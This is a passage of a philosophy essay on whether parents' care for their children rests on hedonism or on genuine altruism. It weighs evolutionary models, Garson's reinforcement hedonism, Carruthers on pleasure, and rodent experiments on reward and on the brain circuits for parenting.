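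But few people have enough children to learn much from counting them. Suppose a woman raises three children on each of two diets, and a child's chance of survival is 50 per cent on one and 70 per cent on the other. The better diet will produce more survivors only about 54 per cent of the time. Someone who enjoys nourishing food gets feedback at every meal. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, describe this small-sample problem as Robson's reason for intermediate goals. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different when those ideas are included.

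Samuelson and Swinkels give a different reason, that people misjudge the consequences of their actions. In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an option after receiving imperfect signals about how likely each choice is to succeed. She has to interpret every signal by the same rule, because selection can't give her accurate background knowledge about every situation. But selection can make her like or dislike the option for its own sake.

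In a version of one of their numerical examples, a mother decides whether to nurse her sick child. If she nurses him, his chance of survival is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she knows exactly what it is. If she doesn't, his chance is always one third, but her estimate of it is random and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose all she wants is for him to survive to carry on her line, so she nurses him only when she estimates that his chance is better with nursing than without.

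When she is exactly undecided, nursing really gives him a 50 per cent chance on average, so she should nurse him. She does best if she also values nursing itself, one third as much as she values his survival. This raises his average chance of survival from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. With perfect knowledge, it would be about 55.6 per cent.

In general, Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the agent does best with no added liking for the option if and only if her two choices are equally good, on average, in the cases where she judges them equal. Her errors in other cases don't matter, because a slightly stronger desire changes her choice only when she is nearly undecided. The ideal strength of a desire therefore depends on the mistakes it has to correct, not just on how useful the action is.

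In a preliminary draft of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) assume that natural selection reflects some of the relevant information and the individual observes the rest. Over many generations, selection could favour a taste for fatty food because it was a vital source of energy, but only the hunter can see where the animals are today. They prove that the individual will make the best choice if her utility is the number of her offspring plus an extra amount for the action itself. The proof assumes, among other things, that more favourable conditions make every action more productive and that actions reinforce one another. Such a person would give up some expected offspring for more food. Similarly, a mother might have inherited a desire to comfort a crying baby but use her own knowledge of this baby to decide how.

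These results explain why an evolved creature might have ultimate desires for things other than descendants, but they don't show whether a parent ultimately desires her child's welfare or her own pleasure. In economics, utility is whatever a person's choices maximise. The mathematics would be the same whether the extra value the mother places on nursing is a desire for her child to be comfortable or an expectation of feeling better herself.

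Samuelson and Swinkels say that people who like sex and know what leads to it don't also need to like courtship. A hedonist can similarly argue that parents who like peace of mind, and know that looking after their children brings it, don't also need an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. But this is true only if parents judge well enough how helping affects their own feelings, so the argument depends on the dispute about reliability.

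### Happiness as an incentive

Rayo and Becker's *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) offers a model that fits hedonism better, in which happiness is a measuring instrument that people use to rank their options. An earlier draft, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, calls happiness "an innate incentive mechanism" that natural selection has shaped to steer people towards goals that favour genetic replication.

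The explanation Collins describes in *The evolution of happiness* starts from limits on how much happiness people can feel. Suppose someone can feel happiness only on a scale from 0 to 100 and can't detect differences smaller than 1. If the scale has to cover everything from no food to 10,000 calories, she can't feel the difference between patches of berries worth 300 and 350 calories. If it covers only 200 to 400 calories, the second patch makes her 25 points happier than the first.

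Rayo and Becker conclude that selection favours a happiness function that measures success relative to a benchmark. The benchmark changes with the person's circumstances, including her past and how her peers are doing, so her happiness keeps returning to its long-term average.

A general mechanism that rescales happiness to suit the circumstances would fit much of what parents feel. They aren't ecstatic every morning that their child is healthy, but they are miserable when the child has a fever and enormously relieved when the child recovers. Such a mechanism would also give hedonists a partial reply to Sober and Wilson's objection that a hedonistic parent would need many finely adjusted feelings, because selection might not have to adjust each feeling separately.

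A hedonist can find out that her happiness returns to its average. Suppose a father has to sell his land to pay for his daughter's treatment. If he believes that he will be about as happy as usual in two years whether or not she recovers, much of his hedonistic reason for selling disappears. An altruistic father can believe the same about his own happiness and still want his daughter to recover.

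Robson and Samuelson (2011) study this kind of conflict in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*. When people's feelings adjust to experience, anticipating the adjustment can distort their choices between the present and the future. The distortion is smaller if the utilities that guide their choices are separate from the ones they later experience. This could explain why, as psychologists report, people routinely choose as if the results will feel better than they do.

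A hedonist could say that the father greatly overestimates the relief he will get from his daughter's recovery, and that selection has preserved this mistake because it keeps him helping. Stich's sub-doxastic hedonist needs an error of this kind. An altruist could answer that if selection has separated what moves the father from what he will feel, there is less reason to think he is moved by an expectation of feeling anything.

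## Is a desire altruistic if pleasure and reward put it there?

Suppose a mother's small son made her happy with his smiles and first steps, and her happiness gradually strengthened her desire for him to do well. He is now fifteen and seldom good company. One night he wakes her with a sharp pain in his side. She thinks that it could be appendicitis and that appendicitis is dangerous, so she drives him to hospital. She never considers how going or staying would make her feel.

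Her reasoning starts from her son's need, but without those years of pleasure she might not have wanted so strongly for him to be well. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, offers a way to describe her. He points out that Bentham's remark about "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure" could mean either that pleasure is all people ever aim at or that pleasure controls which aims they keep.

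### Aiming at pleasure and learning from it

Garson calls the hedonism that Sober and Wilson argued against "inferential hedonism" because it holds that a person comes to want anything besides pleasure and freedom from pain by inferring that it will bring her one or the other.

Reinforcement hedonism is the view that people can have ultimate desires for anything, including another person's welfare, but keep them only because of an association with pleasure or relief from pain. A person needn't have any belief about the association. Garson compares this to natural selection. At any time someone has a pool of ultimate desires, some perhaps innate and others acquired. Pleasure preserves some of them and the rest die out. (He admits that the comparison is loose, since desires don't reproduce.)

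If the mother wants her son to be well for his own sake, inferential hedonism is false. Reinforcement hedonism could still be true, because it allows her to have this desire and only adds a claim about what keeps it going.

A desire can be associated with pleasure even if it is never satisfied. Garson's example is a monk who wants sex all his life and never has it. According to the reinforcement hedonist, the monk's desire lasts because he enjoys imagining sex. Someone can also enjoy imagining revenge while knowing that taking it would be unpleasant. This case is hard for an inferential hedonist to explain, because they have to identify some pleasure that the avenger expects to get.

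The two kinds of hedonist respond to different changes. Suppose a parent could lose her belief that helping makes her feel better, or could stop getting the good feelings themselves, without the other changing:

| What changes | Inferential hedonist | Parent whose desire depends on reward | Parent whose desire doesn't depend on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stops believing that helping feels good, but it still does | Loses the desire | Keeps it | Keeps it |
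| Helping stops feeling good, but she hasn't realised | Keeps it until her belief changes | Gradually loses it | Keeps it |

Stich's sub-doxastic hedonist would keep her desire to help in both cases, but only as long as she cared how she felt. The mother of the fifteen-year-old needn't care how she feels. Her desire isn't instrumental, because it depends on pleasure itself and not on a desire for pleasure.

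### What rats learn from feeling sick

Garson's main evidence comes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who studied how rats come to value the things they work for. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how this research began. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then repeatedly gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. These rats later pressed the lever less than rats that had eaten pellets and been ill at separate times. No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats must have been relying on what they had already learned.

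They might have learned that pellets are a sign of coming illness. Or the illness might have changed how they would react to the taste, so that they stopped valuing the pellets only after eating them again and finding them disgusting.

Balleine and Dickinson tested these explanations by making rats ill only once. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session, and an injection then made them ill. Some of them drank sugar water again before the final test. Only those rats pressed less in the test, while the others kept pressing for a drink that would have made them feel sick. If the rats had simply learned that sugar water leads to illness, all of them should have pressed less.

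A further experiment suggests that the feeling mattered, not just the second taste. Rats learned to work for two drinks, one sweet and one salty, before an injection made them ill. They then tasted both drinks again, but received an anti-nausea drug before tasting one. They later worked harder for the drink they had tasted with the drug, even when the drug had left their bodies.

Experiments involving hunger, thirst, warmth, sex and drugs have produced results similar to those for illness, which Burton and Balleine (2022) review in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*. For example, rats that have learned to press a lever for food while hungry don't immediately press less when they are full. They first have to eat that food while full and discover that it is less appealing. Psychologists call this incentive learning. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced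 value change for decision-making*, a 2018 study in mice, also reports it in the opposite direction, where a food became more valuable after the animals ate it while hungrier.

Dickinson explains these results with his hedonic interface theory. A rat has goals and beliefs about how to achieve them, along with reflexes and habits that respond more directly to its bodily needs. An animal that can form new goals can form harmful ones, such as drinking something poisonous. Pleasure and pain connect the two systems by changing how much the animal values its goals. In a 1994 passage quoted in the lecture notes *An Interface Problem*, Dickinson and Balleine wrote that this arrangement frees goal-directed actions from "the tyranny of primary motivation", meaning direct control by states like hunger.

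On this theory, a rat that works for sugar water wants the sugar water itself. Nausea after drinking makes it want the sugar water less, but avoiding nausea needn't have been its goal. Garson thinks human desires may work the same way, so that a parent's joy increases the value she places on her child's welfare without becoming what she wants.

### How far the experiments support Garson

An inferential hedonist could explain the same results. Perhaps the rat wants a pleasant taste and believes sugar water will provide one. It keeps pressing until it tastes the drink again and learns that its belief is false. Garson accepts that the experiments don't rule this out. He argues that they support at least one of the two kinds of hedonism, and that Sober and Wilson have given independent reasons to reject the inferential kind, which leaves reinforcement hedonism.

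This makes Garson's conclusion depend heavily on the reliability argument. Someone who thinks Stich has answered that argument has little reason to prefer Garson's interpretation of the rat experiments. It also doesn't follow that pleasure is the only thing that preserves ultimate desires. Garson says he has no argument against some other mechanism, and calls this probably the strongest objection to his view. The experiments show that a feeling can change the value of a drink, but none tested whether an animal would stop wanting another animal to be safe.

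Even for food and drink, rats don't always need a second taste before they work less for it. Robert Rescorla trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the foods with illness once. The rats then performed the action that had earned that food less often, although they hadn't tasted it again.

Balleine and colleagues suggest that the explanation is how close an action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get sugar water. Immediately afterwards, they gave eight of the rats an injection that made them ill. The other eight got the same injection six hours later, too late to connect it with the drink. The next day, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less. In another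 experiment, tasting the sugar water again made rats perform the first action less but had no further effect on the second.

If human parents are at all similar, reward might affect different kinds of care in different ways. Any relief a parent gets from picking up a crying baby comes soon after the act, whereas saving for school fees is many steps away from any such relief. Garson's theory fits care like saving for school fees better, because the theory concerns the value of a goal that someone plans to achieve.

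Burton and Balleine use "reinforcement" for a signal that strengthens habits, and "reward" for the emotional feedback that gives a goal its value. Despite its name, Garson's reinforcement hedonism is about what they call reward.

### Wanting something without liking it

Both kinds of hedonist assume that pleasure and desire are closely connected. In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) separate three things that usually occur together when an animal gets a reward. "Liking" is the pleasure of having the reward, "wanting" is the motivation that the reward or a sign of it triggers, and learning connects the reward with the events that predict it.

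Liking and wanting depend on partly different brain systems. Rats and human infants both lick their lips when something tastes good, so researchers can use this reaction to measure liking. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy draft, summarises the effects of stimulating each system. Stimulating a "liking" area makes a rat show more pleasure in its food but not eat more of it. Stimulating a "wanting" area makes it eat more and work harder for food but not show more pleasure.

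Wanting can also change before an animal has experienced any new pleasure. The forum post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares Dickinson's results with an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. Rats learned that when a particular lever appeared, an unpleasantly salty liquid was about to enter their mouths, and they began to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, although they had never tasted the liquid while craving salt.

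This doesn't contradict the experiments on sugar water, because being attracted to a signal is different from working towards a goal. Burton and Balleine say responses to signals can change directly with the animal's bodily state, whereas the value of a goal changes only through experience.

People can apparently want things without liking them too. An addict may feel a powerful urge to take a drug long after it has stopped giving him pleasure. Some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively take more of their medication, L-DOPA, than they need, even though they don't enjoy it much and may know that they don't. If such people also expect no pleasure, inferential hedonism is false. But Garson reports that, according to Berridge, there is no well-documented case of a person who strongly wants something and believes it will bring no pleasure at all. An addict may also expect the drug to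 relieve the urge, which a hedonist can count as freedom from pain.

Wanting also creates a problem for reinforcement hedonism. If repeated drug use strengthens wanting directly, it could preserve a desire without any help from pleasure. Some researchers also think that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, indirectly causes both pleasure and learning. Pleasure would then accompany the strengthening of desires without causing it. Garson accepts that this would undermine his theory, though he doesn't think the evidence is decisive.

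Researchers also disagree about what "wanting" is. Burton and Balleine treat it as a conditioned response to a signal. *Liking versus Wanting* argues that it is a goal, because addicts make elaborate plans to get a drug and will readily take it in an unfamiliar way when they can't take it the usual way. If wanting is a goal, then some ultimate desires don't aim at pleasure, but if it is only a response to a signal, we can learn little from it about ultimate desires.

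That would still not make them altruistic. A mother's strong urge to hold her baby could be a desire for contact rather than a desire for the baby to be well. To tell the difference, one would have to see what she does when the baby would be better off asleep.

### Does it matter where a desire came from?

The mother who drives her son to hospital has an ultimate desire for his welfare, so she is a psychological altruist by Sober and Wilson's definition, even if pleasure has shaped everything she wants. Piccinini and Schulz agree that learning through reward can produce altruists, whom they call nonclassical. Garson thinks this lets us accept both Butler's claim that people want things other than pleasure and Bentham's claim that pleasure governs them.

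One reason to classify desires this way is that we treat beliefs similarly. A girl might learn her multiplication tables because her teacher gave her sweets for correct answers. Her belief that seven times eight is 56 is still about numbers, not sweets, and she can use it for the rest of her life without thinking of the reward.

But someone could reasonably reply that the mother's concern is egoistic at root. Garson himself says the essential claim of hedonism is that our desires for other people's welfare depend on their effect, or presumed effect, on our own pleasure and pain. If that connection were broken, the desires would disappear. If a friend sincerely cared about you, but only while you were good company, you might feel that he never really cared about you for your own sake.

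This suspicion has a long history. Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, observes that people tend to see egoism as natural and to be suspicious of altruism, and that they often argue apparent altruism is only a special form of egoism. Applied to the mother, the argument would be that all her desires ultimately serve her, because pleasure determines which of them survive.

I-for-me talk of this kind runs together the content of a desire and the conditions under which a person has it.

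The mother wants her son to be well even if this doesn't please her, although she might eventually stop wanting it if it never did. Her concern would also end if she suffered a serious brain injury, but this doesn't mean that she is concerned about her brain rather than her son.

The egoist has a point about function. On some philosophical accounts, a desire that persists because it produces pleasure has the function of producing pleasure. The mother's desire could therefore have her pleasure as its function and her son's welfare as its content. But egoists and altruists disagree about what people ultimately want, so the desire's content should settle the dispute. The egoist's point is a reason to worry about how long her concern will last, which matters for reasons separate from whether it is altruistic.

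### Pleasure as a way of seeing value

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives pleasure an even larger role in *Human Motives* (2024) but still thinks people can be altruists. In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), a short summary of the book, he accepts that pleasure and displeasure are a common currency for decisions. Someone deciding whether honey is worth a few bee stings can compare these very different things because one seems pleasant and the other unpleasant.

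If anticipated pleasure and displeasure decide everything, a person who saves a life seems to do it to feel good or to avoid feeling bad, which would leave no room for altruism. Carruthers answers that pleasure is a perception-like representation of value. When someone enjoys a ripe strawberry, her pleasure represents the strawberry as good, much as her eyes represent it as red. She is responding to the strawberry's apparent goodness, not trying to get a feeling.

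According to Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, a person making a decision imagines an option, and the parts of her brain that evaluate things respond with some pleasure or displeasure. On this account, to desire the option is to have that response become part of how she represents it. When the mother imagines her son recovering in hospital, the thought is pleasant, and in feeling that pleasure she experiences his recovery as good. She needn't predict that she will be happy when he recovers.

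Garson holds that pleasure affects which desires last, while Carruthers holds that it is also part of each desire when a person makes a decision. Both deny that pleasure has to be what the person wants.

Carruthers's account explains some cases well. The dying man who wants his daughter to finish school can enjoy the thought of her finishing, although he knows he won't be alive to feel anything when she does. He could enjoy that thought without paying her school fees, so a hedonist can't explain why he pays them by saying that he wants a pleasant thought now.

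The account is less convincing when Carruthers says that pleasure represents adaptive value, which he understands in terms of inclusive fitness. On his view, fitness determines whether a pleasure is accurate, even if the person feeling it isn't thinking about fitness. A mother's pleasure at her son's recovery is normally accurate by this standard, but someone who finds it good to give up her life for strangers would seem to be misperceiving the value of doing so. It is strange to call this a mistake, though she could still be an altruist, since a desire that rests on a mistake can still be for another's good.

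### Would the desire fade if care stopped being rewarding?

Sober and Wilson argued that an altruistic parent keeps her desire to help after many miserable nights, because it doesn't depend on a belief about her own feelings. But if reinforcement hedonism is true, her desire still depends on the feelings themselves, since Garson says that desires with no association with pleasure would "soon disappear". A parent could therefore be a genuine altruist and lack much of the dependability that Sober and Wilson used to explain why altruism evolved.

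Garson denies that the reliability argument can easily be used against his view. Sober and Wilson could assume that altruism and hedonism require similar amounts of energy, because the two differ only in what people want. But a mind that preserves desires through pleasure has different machinery from one that preserves them in some other way, and nobody knows which requires more energy.

Garson is right about energy, but the worry about reliability remains. He himself argues that Stich's hedonist is slightly less reliable than an altruist because her mind has more parts that could fail. By the same reasoning, a desire that needs continuing reward has one more way to fail than a desire that doesn't.

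This problem is more serious the faster the desire fades. Suppose a mother's desire for her baby's comfort starts with a strength of 10, and she gets up at night only if it is at least 3 (these numbers are made up). If every unrewarding night reduces the desire by 5 per cent, she stops getting up after 24 nights. If each reduces it by only 1 per cent, it is still about 4 after 90 nights, and she doesn't stop until after 120. Colic usually ends within a few months, so slow learning could protect the baby. But if the mother is an inferential hedonist who becomes convinced in a single evening that helping will never make her feel better, the baby has no such protection.

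The mother's nights may also be more rewarding than they seem. In the rat experiments, a goal lost value when the rat encountered the goal itself and felt sick. If getting out of bed is miserable but seeing the baby settle still gives her a little pleasure, she may come to hate getting up without valuing the baby's comfort any less. She might then look for an easier way to comfort the baby, or ask someone else to do it, as an altruist would.

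Imagining something pleasant could also reinforce a desire. A father whose adult son refuses to speak to him gets no pleasure from their relationship, but he may enjoy imagining that his son is happy. This makes reinforcement hedonism difficult to test. A mother whose child has been missing for twenty years may find it painful to think about the child, yet still want the child to be safe. A reinforcement hedonist can say that imagining the child safe brings her a moment of relief. If any such moment is enough, almost no lasting desire could count against the theory. A fair test would need parents who get little pleasure from caring for their children or from imagining that their care succeeds, and an independent way to measure that pleasure. Asking them might not be enough, since Carruthers thinks pleasure can be unconscious.

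Carruthers's account weakens a different part of the reliability argument, the claim that Sober and Wilson's altruist could act without first feeling distress. If every desire includes pleasure or displeasure, she can't skip that step entirely. Her child's danger has to strike her as bad, and shock or exhaustion might prevent this. If the altruist in the earlier illustration also needed an emotional response that occurred 90 per cent of the time, she would be no more likely to help than the hedonist.

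A pluralist's backup motive would also be less useful, because both of her motives would depend on the same system for evaluating options. But the altruist would keep her other advantage over an inferential hedonist. Even if she learned that looking after her child wouldn't make her happier, she would have a reason to do it as long as the child's recovery still seemed good to her.

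## What do the brains of parents show about why they give care?

Suppose a parent can no longer get any pleasure or relief from helping her child, and she realises this, but she still knows that the child needs her. If she is a hedonist, who cares for the child only for the sake of pleasure or relief, she should stop. If she is a pluralist, who also wants the child to be well for its own sake, some of her care should continue. On the made-up probabilities used earlier, the hedonist would meet none of her child's needs, while the pluralist would meet 855 out of 1,000.

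Two other kinds of parent complicate the prediction. If a mother's desire is ultimate but needs reward to sustain it, as Garson proposed, she would keep giving care for a while once the reward stopped and then gradually quit, so the result would depend on how long she was observed. Stich's sub-doxastic hedonist would keep giving care for as long as how she felt mattered to her.

A fair test would remove the parent's pleasure and relief and change nothing else, so the parent could still notice that the child was in trouble and help. This is hard to do in people, but neuroscientists can switch small groups of brain cells on and off in mice and rats.

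### The cells that mice need in order to be parents

Much of this research concerns the medial preoptic area, a small part of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reports that female rats with damage there stop grooming their pups, building nests and carrying stray pups back to the nest. They can still move and perceive more or less normally. Researchers have found similar effects in mice, sheep and marmosets.

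*Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) identified some of the brain cells responsible for parenting in mice. Virgin male laboratory mice usually attack pups, but males that have mated become paternal at about the time their own pups are due. Many of the cells active in the medial preoptic area during parenting contained galanin, a chemical messenger. The researchers used a virus to make galanin cells there produce a toxin, which killed about 60 per cent of them on average. Three weeks after mating, only 2 of 14 males that lost more than half of these cells behaved like fathers, compared with 9 of 12 littermates that received the same virus but lacked the gene it needed to make the toxin. Most mothers with similar losses failed to retrieve their pups. Killing about 70 per cent of a different type of cell in the same area had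 no effect on parenting.

Wu and colleagues also made galanin cells respond to light, and shone blue light on them whenever a virgin male touched a pup with his snout. The six males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light, compared with 18 of 19 without it. They also groomed the pups at length when the light was used. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* has since narrowed the search to galanin cells that also carry a receptor for the hormone calcitonin.

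A male who starts grooming a pup when a light comes on has hardly had time to learn that grooming feels good, but the light might have made it feel good at once or changed how the pup seemed to him. The effect of killing the cells is also hard to interpret, since it could remove a concern for pups, the pleasure of tending them, or the link between noticing a pup and responding to it. Hedonists and altruists can both accept that care depends on particular cells, because any motive must depend on some cells.

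### Eager to reach a pup, but not kind to it

Galanin cells in this area connect to about 20 other parts of the brain, with mostly separate groups of cells connecting to each part. In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) used light to switch three of these connections on or off. To measure how much a mouse wanted to reach pups, they put a barrier in its cage that it had to climb over.

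| Where the connection leads | Effect of switching it on | Effect of switching it off in virgin females |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, which helps to organise movements | More grooming of pups, and fewer attacks by virgin males, but no more climbing | Less grooming |
| Ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine cells | More climbing to reach pups, but no change in how the mice treated them | Less climbing |
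| Medial amygdala, which processes social scents | Less fighting between males and less interest among females in a strange male | No clear effect |

When the connection to the ventral tegmental area was switched on, virgin males climbed the barrier to the pups more often but still attacked them. Kohl and colleagues note that this connection is naturally active only during parental behaviour, so the drive would normally lead to care. Even so, a strong drive to reach young animals isn't the same as concern for their welfare.

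The result also bears on Sober and Wilson's claim that two motives are better than one. These connections seem to do different jobs more than they back each other up. The connection that produces grooming doesn't get a mouse over the barrier, so it couldn't take over if the other failed.

Selection does seem to have produced backups for an earlier step in the process, though, which is noticing the pups. Jamieson and Kohl report that a mother rat who loses one of her senses responds to her pups almost as well as before, while losing two or more severely impairs her. This weakens Stich's suggestion that backups usually aren't worth having, but it doesn't show that selection also produced a backup motive.

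### Pups or cocaine

Mother rats will press a lever repeatedly to get a pup. They can press more often for pups than for cocaine in the same apparatus, according to Jamieson and Kohl. *Wired for motherhood* describes an experiment by Hauser and Gandelman in which nursing mice pressed a lever for pups at a much higher rate than virgin females did.

In another kind of experiment, the mother chooses between places. Mattson (2001) adapted this method to compare pups with cocaine in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*. *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli* describes an experiment that began with a check that mother rats spent equal time in two compartments. From the fourth to the seventh day after birth, the mothers in one group had a daily session with pups in one compartment and a daily session on cocaine in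 the other. The researchers then tested where each mother chose to spend her time.

Whether a mother rat prefers pups or cocaine depends on the age of her litter. Wansaw, Pereira and Morrell (2008), in *Characterization of maternal motivation in the lactating rat*, summarise the earlier findings: on day 8 more mothers preferred the compartment associated with pups, but on day 16 most preferred the one associated with cocaine. Seip and Morrell (2007), in *Increasing the incentive salience of cocaine challenges preference for pup- over cocaine-associated stimuli*, found that a more attractive form of cocaine challenged the early preference for pups.

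These results count against Sober and Wilson's argument that it would be hard for selection to make a hedonistic parent's pleasure in her children outweigh every rival pleasure. In rats, selection has made the attraction of newborn pups strong enough to compete with that of cocaine, and the attraction weakens as the pups become less helpless. The presence of pups can also stop hungry mice from eating. Selection was evidently able to get the strength of a parental motive roughly right, whatever the motive is.

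It is harder to say whether that motive is a desire for pleasure. A mother rat who sits in a compartment where she once met pups isn't helping any pup, so her preference suggests that she is attracted to contact with pups. Pressing a lever that delivers a pup is closer to care, because it lets her look after the pup. But a rat who wanted contact with pups would press as eagerly as one who wanted them to be safe.

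### Taking the reward away

Blocking dopamine is an obvious way to try to remove the reward from parenting. In *Dopamine receptor blockade in the nucleus accumbens inhibits maternal retrieval and licking*, Keer and Stern (1999) separated mother rats from their litters for four hours, then infused a dopamine blocker into the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine from the ventral tegmental area. The mothers retrieved and licked their pups less but nursed them more. In *Maternal motivation of lactating rats is disrupted by low dosages of haloperidol*, Stern and Keer (1999) found that even small doses of another dopamine blocker weakened mothers' motivation.

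The continued nursing may be largely a reflex, since suckling itself triggers much of a rat's nursing posture, and pups can suckle more easily from a mother who isn't busy fetching and licking them. An altruist would also keep giving care after the reward had gone. But if nursing is largely a reflex, it is evidence for neither side, like the cow's automatic release of milk.

The drop in retrieving is equally weak evidence for hedonism. Dopamine has more to do with wanting a reward than with enjoying it, so a mother on one of these drugs may like being with her pups as much as ever. The drugs also reduce effort that has nothing to do with pups. In *Mesolimbic dopamine signaling mediates increased hedonic feeding and food seeking* (2026), nursing mice normally worked harder for food than other females, and a dopamine blocker removed the difference. If a drug makes a mother less willing both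 to work for food and to retrieve her pups, the natural explanation is that it has reduced her drive in general.

*Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect* (2008) links neglect in undrugged animals to disturbed dopamine signalling. It also notes that raising rats' dopamine with cocaine before they give birth makes them worse mothers, so more dopamine doesn't always mean more care.

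The brain's own opioids help to make food enjoyable, so studying them can test the role of pleasure in nursing more directly. If rats nursed only for that sort of pleasure, blocking opioids should eventually make them nurse less. Jamieson and Kohl report that blocking them increases nursing and that morphine suppresses maternal behaviour. These findings are a problem for a simple hedonistic account but don't refute it. A rat that got less pleasure from each minute of nursing might nurse for longer to compensate, and morphine has many effects besides pleasure.

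Dopamine may also help animals learn to be better parents. As virgin female mice learn to retrieve pups, their dopamine cells are most active when the mice touch a pup, and respond less as the mice become more skilled. If researchers silence the cells at the moment of contact, the mice retrieve pups less well afterwards. Pérez-Gozalbo, Gutiérrez-Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, found that in mother rats, signs of a pup's arrival activate a region next to the dopamine cells that helps to control them.

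This is the best support for Garson's theory from research on parents, because the reward seems to strengthen care without the mouse having to seek the reward. But the experiment measured how well mice retrieved pups. It didn't test Garson's prediction that an established concern for the pups would fade if the reward stopped.

Some care also appears before animals could have learned it through reward. Jamieson and Kohl describe a preprint which found that young mice abruptly start looking after pups between their 14th and 15th days of life, whatever their previous social experience. If that is right, a good part of the behaviour is unlearned, as we would expect from Piccinini and Schulz's account of classical altruism. Their account also requires an ultimate desire for the pup's welfare, which is much harder to show in such young mice.

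### Is it the noise that bothers her?

A hedonist might say that a mother mouse retrieves a crying pup to stop an unpleasant noise. Some evidence supports this. Pups' distress calls activate cells in the lateral habenula, a brain region involved in unpleasant experiences, and these cells are also active during retrieval. When researchers damage or silence the region, first-time mothers retrieve pups less well and build worse nests.

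But an unpleasant feeling can move a mother to help without relief being her goal, just as fear can make someone want to escape a tiger. The effects of experience also fit the relief theory badly. Virgin females who spend time with pups become better at caring for them, while the brain pathway that makes pups unpleasant weakens. If relief were the only reason to help, less distress should lead to less help. A hedonist can answer that pups also become more rewarding, so pleasure replaces relief as the motive. That is possible, but she then needs a different feeling to explain the same care.

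Jamieson and Kohl report that mother mice faced with a threat tend to run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing. If a mother wanted only to end her own fear, she could do so sooner by running away. The hedonist has to suppose that leaving the pup behind would make her feel even worse.

An experiment could separate these explanations better. Suppose a mother could press one lever to silence a pup's calls and another to bring the pup back to the nest, and had learned what each did. If she wanted only quiet, she would use whichever lever was easier. If she kept choosing the one that brought the pup back, even when it took more presses, she would want something besides quiet. That still wouldn't show that she was an altruist, since she might like having pups in the nest.

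### Mice, rats and human ancestors

A mouse probably lacks the beliefs about her own future feelings that inferential hedonism requires. If she does lack them, inferential hedonism is false of her. But she may not be an altruist either, because wanting a pup to be well requires some idea of well-being, and she may only want the pup to be in the nest.

One could try to find out which she wants by making the nest dangerously hot. A mouse who wants her pups in the nest should keep carrying them back, while one who wants them to be well should carry them out once she has noticed the effect on them. (A reflex that responds to hot pups could produce the same behaviour, so the test would have to include dangers that her ancestors never met.)

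Rodents are more informative about the order in which parental motives evolved. The medial preoptic area is important for care in rats, mice, sheep and marmosets, which suggests that these species inherited its role from a common ancestor. Humans are descended from that ancestor too, so our ancestors probably looked after their young with the help of a similar circuit long before anyone could anticipate feeling guilty for neglecting them.

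This gives Sober and Wilson's argument some support. Whichever motive evolved second, altruism or hedonism, was at a disadvantage unless it made for better parents, and the kind of hedonism that depends on beliefs about one's own feelings seems to have evolved late. If a creature's brain already produced an urge to tend a helpless infant when it saw one, the creature would seem to need only the concept of the infant's welfare to become an altruist.

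But the old circuit could also have made later parents hedonists. If it produced an unpleasant tension whenever a baby cried, a human parent who could reason might notice the tension and help to end it. The history makes altruism somewhat more likely than if parental care had begun with hedonistic reasoning, but it doesn't show what happened when our ancestors began to reason about their children.

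### What changes in human parents

During pregnancy, the hormones oestradiol and progesterone change the brains of mice by acting directly on the galanin cells. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (2023) describes this effect as critical for the start of parenting. Mice whose galanin cells lack the receptor for either hormone don't show the usual increase in parental behaviour during pregnancy.

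Researchers can't remove hormone receptors from women's brains to test what they do, so the human evidence consists mostly of correlations. Jamieson and Kohl report that how these two hormones rise and fall in late pregnancy predicts how sensitively a mother later responds to her baby. The volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells, also changes across much of the brain. These changes track hormone levels and are associated with how a mother responds to her baby's signals and with the quality of their attachment. Some of the changes last for years. Researchers know much less about fathers.

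Hormones may explain why a woman comes to care so much about her baby, but not what she ultimately wants. They could give her a desire for the baby's welfare, or make its cries unbearable to her.

Brain scans show that areas of the dopamine system respond when mothers see or hear infants, often more strongly to their own baby than to a stranger's. The strength of this response is also related to measures of attachment. Other regions, towards the front of the brain, respond to infants' distress.

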